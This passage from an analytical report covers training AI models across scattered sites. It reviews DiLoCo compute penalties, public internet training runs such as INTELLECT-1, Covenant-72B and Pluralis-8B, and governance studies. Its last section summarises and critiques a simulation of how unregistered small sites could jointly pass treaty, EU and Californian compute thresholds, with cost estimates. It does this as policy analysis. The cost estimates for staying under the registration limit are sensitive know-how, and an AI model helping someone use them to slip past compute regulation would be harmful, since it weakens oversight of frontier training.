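| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.2% | not tested | – |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested | – |

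The conversion uses the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to data parallelism, in which the loss is 18.129 × N^−0.0953 for a model with N parameters. With 20 tokens per parameter, compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120 × N², so the loss falls in proportion to compute^−0.0477. This gives

penalty = (split loss / unsplit loss)^21

Small differences in loss are therefore expensive. A loss that is 1% higher costs about 23% more compute.

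The penalty for eight replicas falls steadily as models grow, from 2.2 to 1.25. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, an independent paper, reports a similar trend in loss, which eight replicas raised by 2.4% at 178 million parameters and by 1.6% at 512 million.

DiLoCo with a single replica did slightly better than data parallelism at every model size. A single replica has no others to average with, so the gain comes from the outer momentum step. An owner with one large site could use the same step. Compared with such a run, the compute penalty for eight replicas at 2.4 billion parameters is a factor of about 1.35.

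Charles and colleagues also fitted a separate formula for each number of replicas:

| Run | Loss | Best total batch for 2.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 18.129 × N^−0.0953 | 0.20 million tokens |
| DiLoCo, 1 replica | 18.363 × N^−0.0961 | 0.34 million tokens |
| DiLoCo, 2 replicas | 18.768 × N^−0.0969 | 0.49 million tokens |
| DiLoCo, 4 replicas | 19.762 × N^−0.0992 | 0.67 million tokens |
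| DiLoCo, 8 replicas | 21.051 × N^−0.1018 | 0.71 million tokens |

The batch sizes follow from similar formulas, which appear to count passages of 2,048 tokens.

With more replicas, the loss starts higher but falls slightly faster as the model grows. If these trends continued, four replicas would match data parallelism at about 4 billion parameters and eight at roughly 10 billion. But in a test of four replicas at 10 billion parameters, the loss was 0.3% above that of data parallelism, whereas the formulas predict a loss about 0.4% below it. That is a penalty of only 1.06 to 1.09, and better settings might have reduced it. However, the gap had stopped narrowing, so it would be risky to assume that the penalty disappears in large models.

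Developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. When Charles and colleagues repeated some runs with 4 and 16 times as much text, using up to four replicas, the comparison between the methods hardly changed.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 10,000 sites

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) condenses these results into two figures. Going from one replica to eight costs as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5, and "naively", as the article puts it, 10,000 replicas would need 6 times the compute. The article gives no formula, but both figures fit

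penalty = M^0.195

where M is the number of replicas. The formula gives 1.50 for 8 replicas and 6.03 for 10,000.

Epoch AI cites two tables from the study by Charles and colleagues. One contains the losses above, which support 1.5 as a middle value because it is the penalty for the 335-million-parameter model. The other, at least in one version of the study, shows only how far the fitted formulas differed from the measured values, so it cannot support the estimate.

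The estimated penalty for 10,000 replicas depends heavily on the model size it is extrapolated from. If the penalty grows as a power of M, the result for 2.4 billion parameters gives a penalty of 2.7, and the result for 35 million gives 35. Charles and colleagues also fitted a single formula to all their DiLoCo runs, loss = 19.226 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116. It implies a penalty of M^0.236 relative to one replica, or 1.6 for 8 replicas and 8.8 for 10,000. This formula does not account for how the gap narrows in larger models, and other formulas they tried predicted the loss better.

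More recently, Belilovsky and colleagues trained 512-million-parameter models with up to 96 replicas and four inner optimisers. They also trained unsplit 178-million-parameter models, so one can estimate how much compute an unsplit run would have needed to reach each loss. The table compares split AdamW runs with an unsplit AdamW run. It also compares the best optimiser for each number of replicas with the best unsplit run.

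| Replicas | Penalty with AdamW | Penalty with the best optimiser | M^0.195 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.15 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 32 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 64 | 8.4 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 96 | over 8.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

With AdamW, the optimiser in the original DiLoCo, the penalty passes 6 between 32 and 64 replicas. The 512-million-parameter model with 64 replicas ended with a loss of 2.881, almost the same as the 2.880 of an unsplit 178-million-parameter model that used an eighth of the compute. The losses in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* imply a similar penalty of about 7 for 64 replicas. The two studies share several authors, so they are not fully independent.

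With the best optimisers, the penalty stays close to or below Epoch AI's curve. SOAP was best for up to 32 replicas, and SPlus was best for 64 and 96. Both need more memory than AdamW because they store extra data for each layer.

*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* presents IsoLoCo, which keeps AdamW within each replica and instead changes how the sites combine their updates, so that a few dominant directions no longer outweigh the rest. At 512 million parameters and 64 replicas, this lowered the loss from 2.863 to 2.716. The penalty is about 3 compared with an unsplit run that also uses IsoLoCo.

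The table suggests that the 20 sites in Scher and Thiergart's example, with one replica each, would have a penalty of about 2.5 with AdamW and 1.4 with the best optimisers. A run on 100,000 H100s would train a much larger model, which should reduce the penalty. When the model grew from 178 million to 512 million parameters, the increase in loss with 64 replicas fell from 11% to 9% with AdamW and from 3.1% to 1.4% with SPlus. Larger runs also use larger batches, whereas each of the 64 replicas in the 512-million-parameter tests processed only 16 passages per step, which made its gradients unusually noisy.

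Overlapping the exchanges with training may add to the penalty when there are many replicas. In Eager DiLoCo, one such method, each replica substitutes its own latest change for its share of the average until the real average arrives. *LACCO* (2026) compares this with ordinary DiLoCo on a 134-million-parameter model. Eager DiLoCo's loss was 0.2% higher with 2 replicas and 9.6% higher with 16 (3.445 against 3.143). *LACCO*'s proposed method kept the loss within 1% of ordinary DiLoCo's for up to 16 replicas. Most settings stayed fixed as the number of replicas changed, so better tuning might have narrowed these gaps.

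No published test comes close to 10,000 replicas. The compute penalty at that scale could be 6, but the evidence does not rule out a value several times higher or less than half as high.

### Why some tests show no loss at eight replicas

In the first DiLoCo experiments, eight replicas did slightly better than data parallelism. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that eight replicas matched data parallelism on benchmarks for models of up to 9 billion parameters.

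Uneven tuning may have favoured DiLoCo in the first experiments, by Douillard and colleagues, whereas Charles and colleagues searched for the best settings for both methods. Settings can matter as much as splitting. With 64 replicas of a 512-million-parameter model, Belilovsky and colleagues reduced the loss by 1.2% just by making AdamW's running averages cover more steps. Getting the same reduction from extra compute would take about a third more. Douillard and colleagues also started from a partly trained model, while Charles and colleagues trained every model from scratch. Douillard and colleagues used small models, but that probably doesn't explain their good result, since splitting usually hurts small models more.

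The benchmark results are easier to reconcile with the scaling laws. For a model with 2.4 billion parameters, eight replicas raised the loss by only 1.1%, and the difference may be even smaller in larger models. Benchmarks are too coarse to detect such small differences reliably. On a test with 1,000 questions, a score of 50% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points from the choice of questions alone. Two models can therefore score about the same even if one needed 20% more compute.

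One independent replication had a much worse outcome. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) added DiLoCo to nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's open-source program that trains a small chatbot through every stage. They trained a model of about 550 million parameters on eight replicas at H = 100. It scored 0.179 on CORE, nanochat's combined benchmark for the first stage, compared with 0.207 for data parallelism. Its loss was 0.15 to 0.20 higher, whereas Charles and colleagues found a gap of only 0.045 for a model of this size at H = 30.

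The difference grew when Acker and colleagues trained both models on conversations and example answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, the data-parallel model scored 33.0% and the DiLoCo model scored 24.7%, which is no better than guessing. Switching the DiLoCo model to data parallelism for the later stages did not help, as it then scored 24.5%.

Acker and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo damaged the model in a way that later training could not repair, but poor settings are at least as likely an explanation. They based their settings on the study by Charles and colleagues, which used AdamW, whereas nanochat combines AdamW with another optimiser, Muon. They report no search for better values. A model this small also scores only slightly better than chance on such tests, so even a moderate deficit can reduce its score to chance. Their result is weak evidence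 about the penalty in a well-tuned run, but it shows that an inexperienced team could lose far more than the scaling laws predict. It also suggests that researchers should test split models after fine-tuning as well as before.

### When more sites stop saving time

Adding sites can shorten a run in two ways. If the total batch stays the same, each site processes less text per step and finishes the step sooner, but with enough sites, each one has too little text to keep its chips busy. If each site processes as much text per step as before, the total batch grows, and the run needs fewer steps to process the same amount of text.

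The second way has a limit too. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) defines the critical batch size as the largest batch for which doubling the batch still roughly halves the number of steps. Beyond that, each doubling saves fewer steps. A common approximation is

steps = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch / batch)

Suppose the critical batch is 16 million tokens, the minimum number of steps is 50,000, and each site processes 2 million tokens per step. The table leaves out the splitting penalty and uses a constant step time.

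| Sites | Total batch (million tokens) | Steps | Time compared with 8 sites | Compute compared with 8 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 450,000 | 4.5 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 16 | 100,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 32 | 75,000 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 128 | 56,250 | 0.56 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 50,400 | 0.50 | 63 |

With 1,000 sites, the run takes half as long as with 8 but uses 63 times as much compute. It needs at least 50,000 steps no matter how many sites it uses.

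DiLoCo raises this limit somewhat. In tests by Charles and colleagues, results with data parallelism got worse quickly as the batch grew, while DiLoCo was much less sensitive to batch size. According to their formulas, the best batch for a 2.4-billion-parameter model is about 3.5 times as large with eight DiLoCo replicas as with data parallelism. The DiLoCo run therefore needs less than a third as many steps, and with enough chips it could finish sooner than the data-parallel run even on a fast network.

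However, the best batch size grows much more slowly than the number of replicas. The formula fitted to all the DiLoCo runs makes it proportional to M^0.34, where M is the number of replicas, so using eight times as many replicas only doubles the best batch and cuts each replica's share to a quarter. For a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 10,000 replicas, the formula gives a best batch of about 8,000 passages, less than one per replica. For 100 billion parameters, it gives between two and three passages per replica, too few for a small site to run an efficient pipeline. The owner would have to use a batch larger than the best one or leave out many of the sites.

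## What have the INTELLECT runs and other runs over the internet achieved?

Most public runs over the internet have combined 4 to 20 replicas at a time and produced working language models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. The largest run took roughly a thousandth of the compute used to train a leading 2025 model.

### Ten billion parameters on three continents

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the first training run over the internet with a 10-billion-parameter model. Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for decentralised training, ran it from 10 October to 22 November 2024. The model was trained on 1 trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Thirty companies and individuals lent servers with eight H100s each, in up to eight data centres across North America, Europe and Asia. The run started with 4 servers and grew to as many as 14,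 or 112 H100s.

Each server trained its own replica with DiLoCo and sent its changes as 8-bit numbers every 100 inner steps (about 38 minutes). This cut traffic by a factor of 400 compared with exchanging 32-bit gradients at every step. The links between servers carried 500 Mbps to 4 Gbps, and their speed sometimes dropped without warning. A background program kept measuring the links and rearranged the ring in which the servers passed data, so that its slowest link was as fast as possible.

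When a new server joined, the others paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it copied the current model from one of them. Jaghouar and colleagues had also tried letting the others keep training during the copying, but the new server's loss then rose briefly. Since servers joined only every few days, the team preferred the pause. Each server sent a signal every two seconds, and the software removed any server that sent none for six seconds. The run handled occasional departures well, but when 4 of 12 servers disappeared at once, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint.

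Sources give different figures for how long the chips waited during exchanges. The measured median was 103 seconds when all servers were in the United States, 382 seconds with servers in Europe as well, and 469 seconds with servers in Asia too. The chips therefore spent 96%, 86% and 83% of their time computing. Epoch AI gives 7 minutes of exchange for every 38 minutes of training, which puts computing at 84% of the time, between the last two measurements. Jaghouar and colleagues also write that a global exchange took about 10 minutes and that exchanges used only 2 to 10% of the total time. These figures are inconsistent, because 10 minutes of exchange for every 38 minutes of training would be 21% of the total. The measurements imply 4 to 17%.

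Utilisation was 43% without any exchange, 41% within the United States and 36% across all three continents. With 14 servers, each has to send about 150 gigabits per exchange, so the global median exchange time corresponds to about 320 Mbps per server. The average rate over a whole round is only about 55 Mbps per server.

At 36% utilisation, 112 H100s could have finished the training in about 17 days, but the run took 42. One reason is that it had fewer than 14 servers for much of the time. Another seems to be interruptions. The final phase began at step 74,700, about 80% of the way through, so the run had roughly 93,000 steps. At 45 minutes per 100 steps, including the exchange, these would take about 29 days. Pauses for new servers, restarts and similar interruptions probably took up the other 13 days.

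INTELLECT-1 was mediocre for its time. On MMLU it scored 37.5%, while Meta's first Llama models, also trained on 1 trillion tokens, scored 35.1% with 7 billion parameters and 46.9% with 13 billion. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a text, INTELLECT-1 scored 72.3% and the two Llama models scored 78.2% and 81.1%. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model from the same period trained with similar compute. Jaghouar and colleagues didn't report training the same model at a single site, so their results can't separate the effect of splitting the training from that of the data and other choices.

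### A model seven times larger

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. In March 2026 they called the run the largest of its kind.

Anyone with at least eight B200s, the Nvidia generation after the H100, could join without approval, and a blockchain handled coordination and rewards. At least 70 participants contributed over the run. Each round used updates from at most 20 of them, and from 16.9 on average.

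Open admission lets in participants who send useless or harmful updates, so a checking program measured how much each update in a sample reduced the model's loss. It penalised participants whose updates helped less on the text assigned to them than on other text, since they had probably not trained on their assigned text. The software also rescaled the updates so that no single one could dominate the average. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and about 30% of the submissions had no effect on the model.

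The participants used SparseLoCo and exchanged updates every 30 steps. They sent 64 values from each block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. Each block therefore took 896 bits instead of the 131,072 it would take at 32 bits per value, which gives the reported 146-fold compression. Compared with 16-bit values, the compression is 73-fold.

Each round allowed 20 minutes for training and took another 70 seconds on average for the exchange. Lidin and colleagues report that participants spent 94.5% of their time computing, but they count the whole 20-minute window as computing, however hard the chips worked. A participant with eight B200s processed 11.8 million tokens per round, a utilisation of only about 22% if each chip has a peak speed of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s.

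The reported link speeds are also hard to reconcile with a 70-second exchange. Lidin and colleagues assume that each participant downloads at no more than 500 Mbps and uploads at no more than 110 Mbps. Each participant has to download compressed updates of about 16 gigabits from up to 19 others. Downloading all 19 at 500 Mbps takes about 10 minutes, which would leave at most two thirds of the time for computing. Finishing in 70 seconds requires more than 4 Gbps. The numbers would roughly fit if the limits were in megabytes per second instead of megabits. Because of this discrepancy, the run is weak evidence that a model of this size can train efficiently over a consumer connection.

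Covenant-72B was much better than INTELLECT-1. *Covenant-72B* compares the model with two trained in ordinary data centres: K2 (65 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion training tokens) and Llama 2 70B (2 trillion tokens). Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, against 65.5% for K2 and 65.6% for Llama 2. It did slightly worse on HellaSwag, scoring 80.6% against 82.9% for K2 and 84.3% for Llama 2. After fine-tuning, it followed instructions better than the other two but scored 63.9% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, where K2 scored 79.0%.

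This shows that a split run can produce a model comparable to good open models of a few years earlier. Splitting may still have lowered the model's quality, because training data have improved since Llama 2 came out in 2023 and could have offset any loss. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled.

Training at a larger scale does not guarantee a good model. Lidin and colleagues tested Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from Nous Research, another developer of decentralised training, after it had been trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. That training had used about five times the compute of INTELLECT-1, but the model scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing.

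Before Covenant-72B was complete, Epoch AI estimated that stronger compression would let a set-up like INTELLECT-1's train a model eight times as large. With a matching increase in training text, that would take 64 times as much compute. Covenant-72B came close to that model size but used only eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1. A shortage of chips seems to have limited it more than bandwidth did. Participation was lower than planned, and the team had to extend the training schedule to reach its target number of tokens.

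### Consumer chips that each hold part of the model

In both of these runs, every participant needed a server large enough for the whole model. Pluralis removed that requirement by splitting the model into a pipeline across machines. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens between 14 May and 23 June 2026, using 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP.

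The model had seven stages, with several machines at each. Much as in SWARM, each microbatch went through one machine per stage, and faster machines got more work. A version of the compression from *Subspace Networks* reduced the activations for one passage from about 670 megabits to 7. With this compression, a machine in the middle of the pipeline has to send roughly 40 megabits per second and receive as much at the run's normal speed.

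Machines at the same stage took their training steps separately. Every 20 steps, they averaged 5% of their parameters in the background, so each parameter was averaged once every 400 steps. A new machine spent 500 steps, about seven hours, catching up before its parameters were included in the average.

Of the 330 outside machines, 55% had gaming chips such as the RTX 4090 and 5090, 22% had a data-centre chip called the L40S, and others had professional graphics cards. About 60 machines took part at once. The median download speed was 703 Mbps, and Pluralis rejected machines below 200 Mbps. Half of the machines had at least 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, far more than a home computer, so many were probably servers.

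Pluralis also supplied 44 machines of its own. They ran the first and last stages alone and helped run the five in between. Those at the first and last stages provided 30% of the total peak speed. If the company's other machines were equally fast, Pluralis contributed more than half of the computing power.

Together, the chips had a peak speed equal to about 40 H100s. Utilisation was 24%, and the run processed 63% as many tokens per unit of peak speed as an ordinary H100 cluster training a similar model. At its steady speed of 170,000 tokens per second, the system would need 34 days to process the 500 billion tokens, while 40 H100s in a data centre would need about 21. This comparison is an unusually direct measure of the combined loss from mixed chips, slow links and unreliable machines.

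The run also withstood machines joining 669 times and leaving 607 times. When many left at once around step 40,000, the loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps. In separate tests with 1-billion-parameter models, training tolerated speed differences of up to 10 to 1. Training degraded only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging.

Avraham and colleagues found that the loss was only slightly higher than in a run on a dedicated cluster. But they stopped the cluster run after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. It also used the same compressed model and partial averaging, so the comparison leaves out any harm from the compression itself. Obeidi and colleagues found that the original form of this compression substantially harmed smaller models.

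### A 107-billion-parameter test on throttled links

DiLoCoX-107B is the largest model in this group by parameter count, but its training was only a short test. In *DiLoCoX*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) at China Mobile and the company Zero Gravity Labs used 160 A800s in 20 servers and emulated a slow network by capping the connections at 1 Gbps in software. The servers were probably in the same data centre, without the delays and failures of links between distant sites.

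The training text came from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with only about 100 million words, and training lasted 4,000 steps. Qi and colleagues don't give a token total, but they report a speed of 3,728 tokens per second, which corresponds to about 5% of the chips' peak performance. At that speed, a month of training would cover fewer than 10 billion tokens, under 1% of the number INTELLECT-1 was trained on, and reaching 20 tokens per parameter would take 18 years.

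Qi and colleagues stress that their method was 357 times as fast as ordinary data parallelism over the same links. But ordinary data parallelism managed only 10.4 tokens per second, so almost any low-communication method would have been much faster. They also call the effect on quality negligible, although the loss was almost 8% higher with their method (4.20 versus 3.90). The test shows that software can divide a model of this size between servers and train it over slow links, but it did not produce a usable 107-billion-parameter model.

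The table compares the four runs. The utilisation figures for DiLoCoX-107B and Covenant-72B are estimates from their reported speeds, and Covenant-72B's duration is an estimate from its average number of participants.

| | INTELLECT-1 | DiLoCoX-107B | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Oct–Nov 2024 | Reported June 2025 | Reported March 2026 | May–June 2026 |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 107 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
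| Tokens | 1 trillion | Not stated | 1.1 trillion | 500 billion |
| FLOP | 6 × 10^22 | Not stated | 4.8 × 10^23 | 3.1 × 10^22 |
| Sites | Up to 8 data centres | Emulated | 17 participants on average | About 100 machines at a time |
| Chips | Up to 112 H100s | 160 A800s | At least 8 B200s per participant | Mixed, equal to about 40 H100s |
| Utilisation | 36–41% | About 5% | About 22% | 24% |
| Duration | 42 days | Not stated | About 80 days | 40 days |

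### Why reinforcement learning is easier to scatter

All four runs were pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers often then use reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. Generating the attempts and training on them have very different requirements.

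Most of the machines only generate attempts at problems. Each downloads a copy of the model, works alone and sends back the text. It does not compute gradients or average anything with other machines. A smaller group of chips at one site collects the scored attempts, updates the model and sends out the new version.

The generating machines don't have to wait for that version either. They can keep working with a slightly older copy, often 2 to 5 updates behind according to Epoch AI, while the new parameters transfer. For a model with 32 billion parameters at 16-bit precision, a full copy is 512 gigabits, which a 1 Gbps link carries in less than nine minutes. The attempts they send back are far smaller, since even 10,000 tokens take up only a few tens of kilobytes.

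This also solves most of the straggler problem. A slow chip returns fewer attempts in the same time without delaying the others. If a machine fails, the run loses only that machine's unfinished attempts. The main limits are that each machine must have enough memory to run the model and must download new versions fast enough to stay reasonably current.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to a 32-billion-parameter model, using volunteers' machines around the world. The central site sent each new version of the model to relay servers, and the volunteers' machines downloaded it from there in pieces. The relay servers kept only the latest five versions because the system usually rejected attempts made with outdated ones.

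Volunteers could cheat by running a smaller model, so their software recorded a fingerprint of the model's internal results every 32 tokens, which slowed generation by only about 1%. Checking machines recomputed these results with the correct model and compared them with the fingerprints. Checking an attempt can be up to 100 times faster than generating it, because a model can process finished text all at once but has to write new text one token at a time.

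According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines generated attempts at problems for INTELLECT-2, and generation used four times as much compute as training. This was partly because the system discarded many attempts. If all the attempts at a problem score the same, they don't show which kind of answer is better, so the model learns nothing from them.

At that ratio, only a fifth of the compute has to be in a well-connected cluster. But reinforcement learning needs a capable model to start from. INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so its own compute excludes pre-training.

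Prime Intellect specialises in scattered training, but it used a single cluster for its next, larger run, when it had access to one. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a model with 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for each token. The company built it on another existing model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base, and used up to 512 H200s for the reinforcement learning, which Epoch AI notes took place in a centralised setting. The software was again asynchronous, so some of the work could probably have been done elsewhere.

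### The distance to the frontier

xAI's Grok 4, one of the leading models of 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. That is about 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B, 8,000 times as much as INTELLECT-1 and 16,000 times as much as Pluralis-8B. Newer closed models have no published estimates, so the current gap could be larger.

The draft treaty's limits are much lower. INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B fall within the range it would supervise, and Covenant-72B used almost half of the 10^24 FLOP at which the treaty's ban would begin. Volunteers are thus already close to such a ban, though still far from the frontier.

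Epoch AI estimates that the compute used by decentralised projects grew about 600,000-fold between 2020 and 2025, or roughly 20-fold per year, compared with 5-fold per year for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. But the early projects were tiny, which makes fast growth easier. Covenant-72B used eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1 and appeared about 16 months after that run ended, which implies growth of roughly 5-fold per year, no faster than frontier models. Two runs can't establish a trend, but they give a reason to doubt that the 20-fold rate will last.

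Epoch AI thinks frontier-size training runs over the internet are probably technically feasible. It mainly doubts whether volunteers can gather enough chips. The world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, and the largest data centres each held about 300,000, less than 2% of the total. Many of the remaining chips are idle at times, but a volunteer project could reach only a fraction of them.

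Two earlier networks suggest how large such a project could become. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins on their own computers, reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s at its peak. At that speed, a 100-day run would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. The Bitcoin network, whose members earn money, has equipment worth about $30 billion. The same sum spent on AI chips and data centres could support a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

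From these cases, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, but are unlikely to reach frontier scale this decade. That projection may start from too high an estimate of current speed. Epoch AI puts the effective speed of the network behind Covenant-72B at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 300 times less than that of a leading data centre. The batch size and round length in *Covenant-72B* imply only about 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s with 20 participants, which would make the data centre nearly 4,000 times faster.

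### Why a state is different from volunteers

The doubts about recruiting volunteers don't apply to a state that already owns its chips. It can assign them to a run full time, whereas INTELLECT-1 had to begin with 4 servers and wait for others to join. The number of chips the state owns limits the size of the run.

A state also needs less protection against dishonest participants. It can install the same software everywhere and would not have to discard 30% of the updates, as Covenant-72B did, or check each site's work for fraud, though it still has to detect faulty machines. It can choose which chips go to which site and, within its budget, how fast the links are. Pluralis had to accept whatever chips and connections its contributors had, as long as they met a minimum standard.

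Volunteer projects can replace lost machines with new ones from outside. Covenant-72B always had more active participants than it needed, and Pluralis had a queue of 612 would-be contributors, of whom it admitted 208. A state with a fixed stock of chips would have to keep spares or continue with fewer.

A state's stock of chips could also be much larger than the number used in any of these runs. The 10,000 H100s and 10,000 A100s in the earlier example have about 36 times the combined peak speed of 20 Covenant-72B participants with eight B200s each. The public runs are therefore good evidence that training over slow links works with a few hundred chips, but none used tens of thousands.

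## What do governance studies conclude about training on scattered chips?

The public runs posed a problem for regulating AI by counting chips or training compute. After INTELLECT-1, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark noted in his newsletter Import AI (2024) that much of AI policy assumes the frontier will depend on large, centralised blocks of compute. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* made a similar point about laws that apply above a set number of FLOP.

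Rahman's 2026 study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives the most detailed estimate of how far this could go. Rahman simulated a run in which each site has a 100 Mbps consumer connection and at most 16 H100-equivalents, the draft treaty's limit for unregistered clusters. The simulator covers only pre-training, since later stages are easier to spread across sites. Rahman concludes that such a run could exceed the compute thresholds in the draft treaty, EU law and Californian law. The estimate for the lowest threshold looks sound, but the estimate for the highest is much less reliable.

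### The efficiency model

The simulator converts the operations that scattered chips perform into the number a single cluster would need for the same result:

equivalent compute = operations performed × efficiency

The efficiency is the product of up to four factors:

| Factor | What causes the loss | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Inner steps | Replicas train alone between exchanges | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| Compression | Sites send shortened, slightly inaccurate updates | 0.99 at 150-fold compression |
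| Replica divergence | The average combines many replicas that saw different text | 0.15 to 0.90 |
| Pipelines | Sites that share a replica compress the activations they exchange | 1 if every site holds a whole replica |

The inner-step factor is 1 − α × log₁₀(H), where H is the number of inner steps and α shrinks as models grow. For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so 50 inner steps give a factor of 0.91. The compression value comes from Covenant-72B. Replica divergence causes most of the loss, and Rahman follows Charles and colleagues in assuming that this divergence is also milder in larger models.

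A separate factor accounts for model size. Each site's memory limits the size of the model it can hold, so a long run trains that model on far more text than is efficient. A larger model trained on less text would have reached the same quality with less compute. In the simulated run on 34 sites, a 160-billion-parameter model trains on seven times the ideal amount of text per parameter. The run counts as 10^25 FLOP, but the resulting model is only as good as a model of well-chosen size trained with 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

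The table shows the cheapest set-up that Rahman's simulator found for each target. The costs cover hardware only.

| Equivalent compute (FLOP) | Sites | Parameters | Efficiency | Compute after the size adjustment | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10^24 | 2 | 91 billion | 0.80 | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 3.4 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-V3) | 7 | 160 billion | 0.60 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $6.3 million |
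| 1.0 × 10^25 | 34 | 160 billion | 0.37 | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 101 | 160 billion | 0.26 | 7.8 × 10^24 | $91 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | 250 billion | 0.15 | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
| 6.6 × 10^25 (GPT-5) | 2,880 | 180 billion | 0.42 | 1.9 × 10^25 | $2.3 billion |
| 1.0 × 10^26 | 4,706 | 180 billion | 0.39 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

The draft treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. The EU AI Act requires safety evaluations above 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports above 10^26. Using unregistered sites to pass these thresholds would cost about $1.6 million for 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26. Rahman estimates that training with 10^25 FLOP this way would cost about three times as much as using a single cluster.

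### How far to trust the figures

Rahman's model looks conservative for up to about a hundred sites. An efficiency of 0.80 means a splitting penalty of 1.26 for two sites, where Charles and colleagues measured almost none. The penalty is 2.7 for 34 sites and 3.9 for 101, compared with 2.0 and 2.5 on Epoch AI's curve. In experiments by Belilovsky and colleagues with 64 replicas of a much smaller AI model, the penalty ranged from 2.1 with the best optimiser to 8.4 with AdamW, so Rahman's values are at least plausible.

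The last two rows are much less trustworthy. Their efficiency rises back to about 0.4 despite having far more sites. In these set-ups, two sites share each replica as a pipeline, and the replicas exchange updates every 3 steps instead of every 19. Rahman's results imply that frequent exchanges remove most of the loss from having many replicas. But Belilovsky and colleagues found a large loss with only 64 replicas even when they averaged after every step, and these set-ups have 1,440 and 2,353 replicas.

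The efficiency figure also leaves out idle time. The first five rows match what the chips would do in 740 days at 40% utilisation. At that rate, the roughly 75,000 H100s in the last row would perform 3.8 × 10^27 operations in that time, but the row implies only about 2.5 × 10^26. The chips are apparently idle more than 90% of the time, presumably waiting for activations to cross the 100 Mbps links. In a single cluster, the same chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 19 days.

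Rahman concludes that distributed training can produce frontier-level models above every existing or proposed threshold, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its workshop papers repeats this. Both parts of the claim are overstated. After the adjustment for model size, even the largest run is equivalent to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about the compute of GPT-4 and a 24th of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Rahman considers the adjustment too harsh because developers often train small models for longer on purpose, to make them cheaper to use. That objection is fair when the excess is moderate, but this model gets 51 times the ideal amount of text per parameter. On thresholds, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists two proposals that would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP, ten times the largest run in the table.

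### Why the runs last 740 days

The time limit comes from a formula in Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run*. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting early leaves more time to train, but starting later means better chips for the same money. If the compute that a dollar buys grows at a rate g, a run that starts at time S and ends at time T performs an amount proportional to

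e^(g × S) × (T − S)

This is largest when the run lasts 1/g. A longer run would lose to one that started later on better hardware. Better software and growing budgets also reward waiting, so Rahman adds up all three rates:

longest useful run = 1 / (hardware growth + software growth + spending growth)

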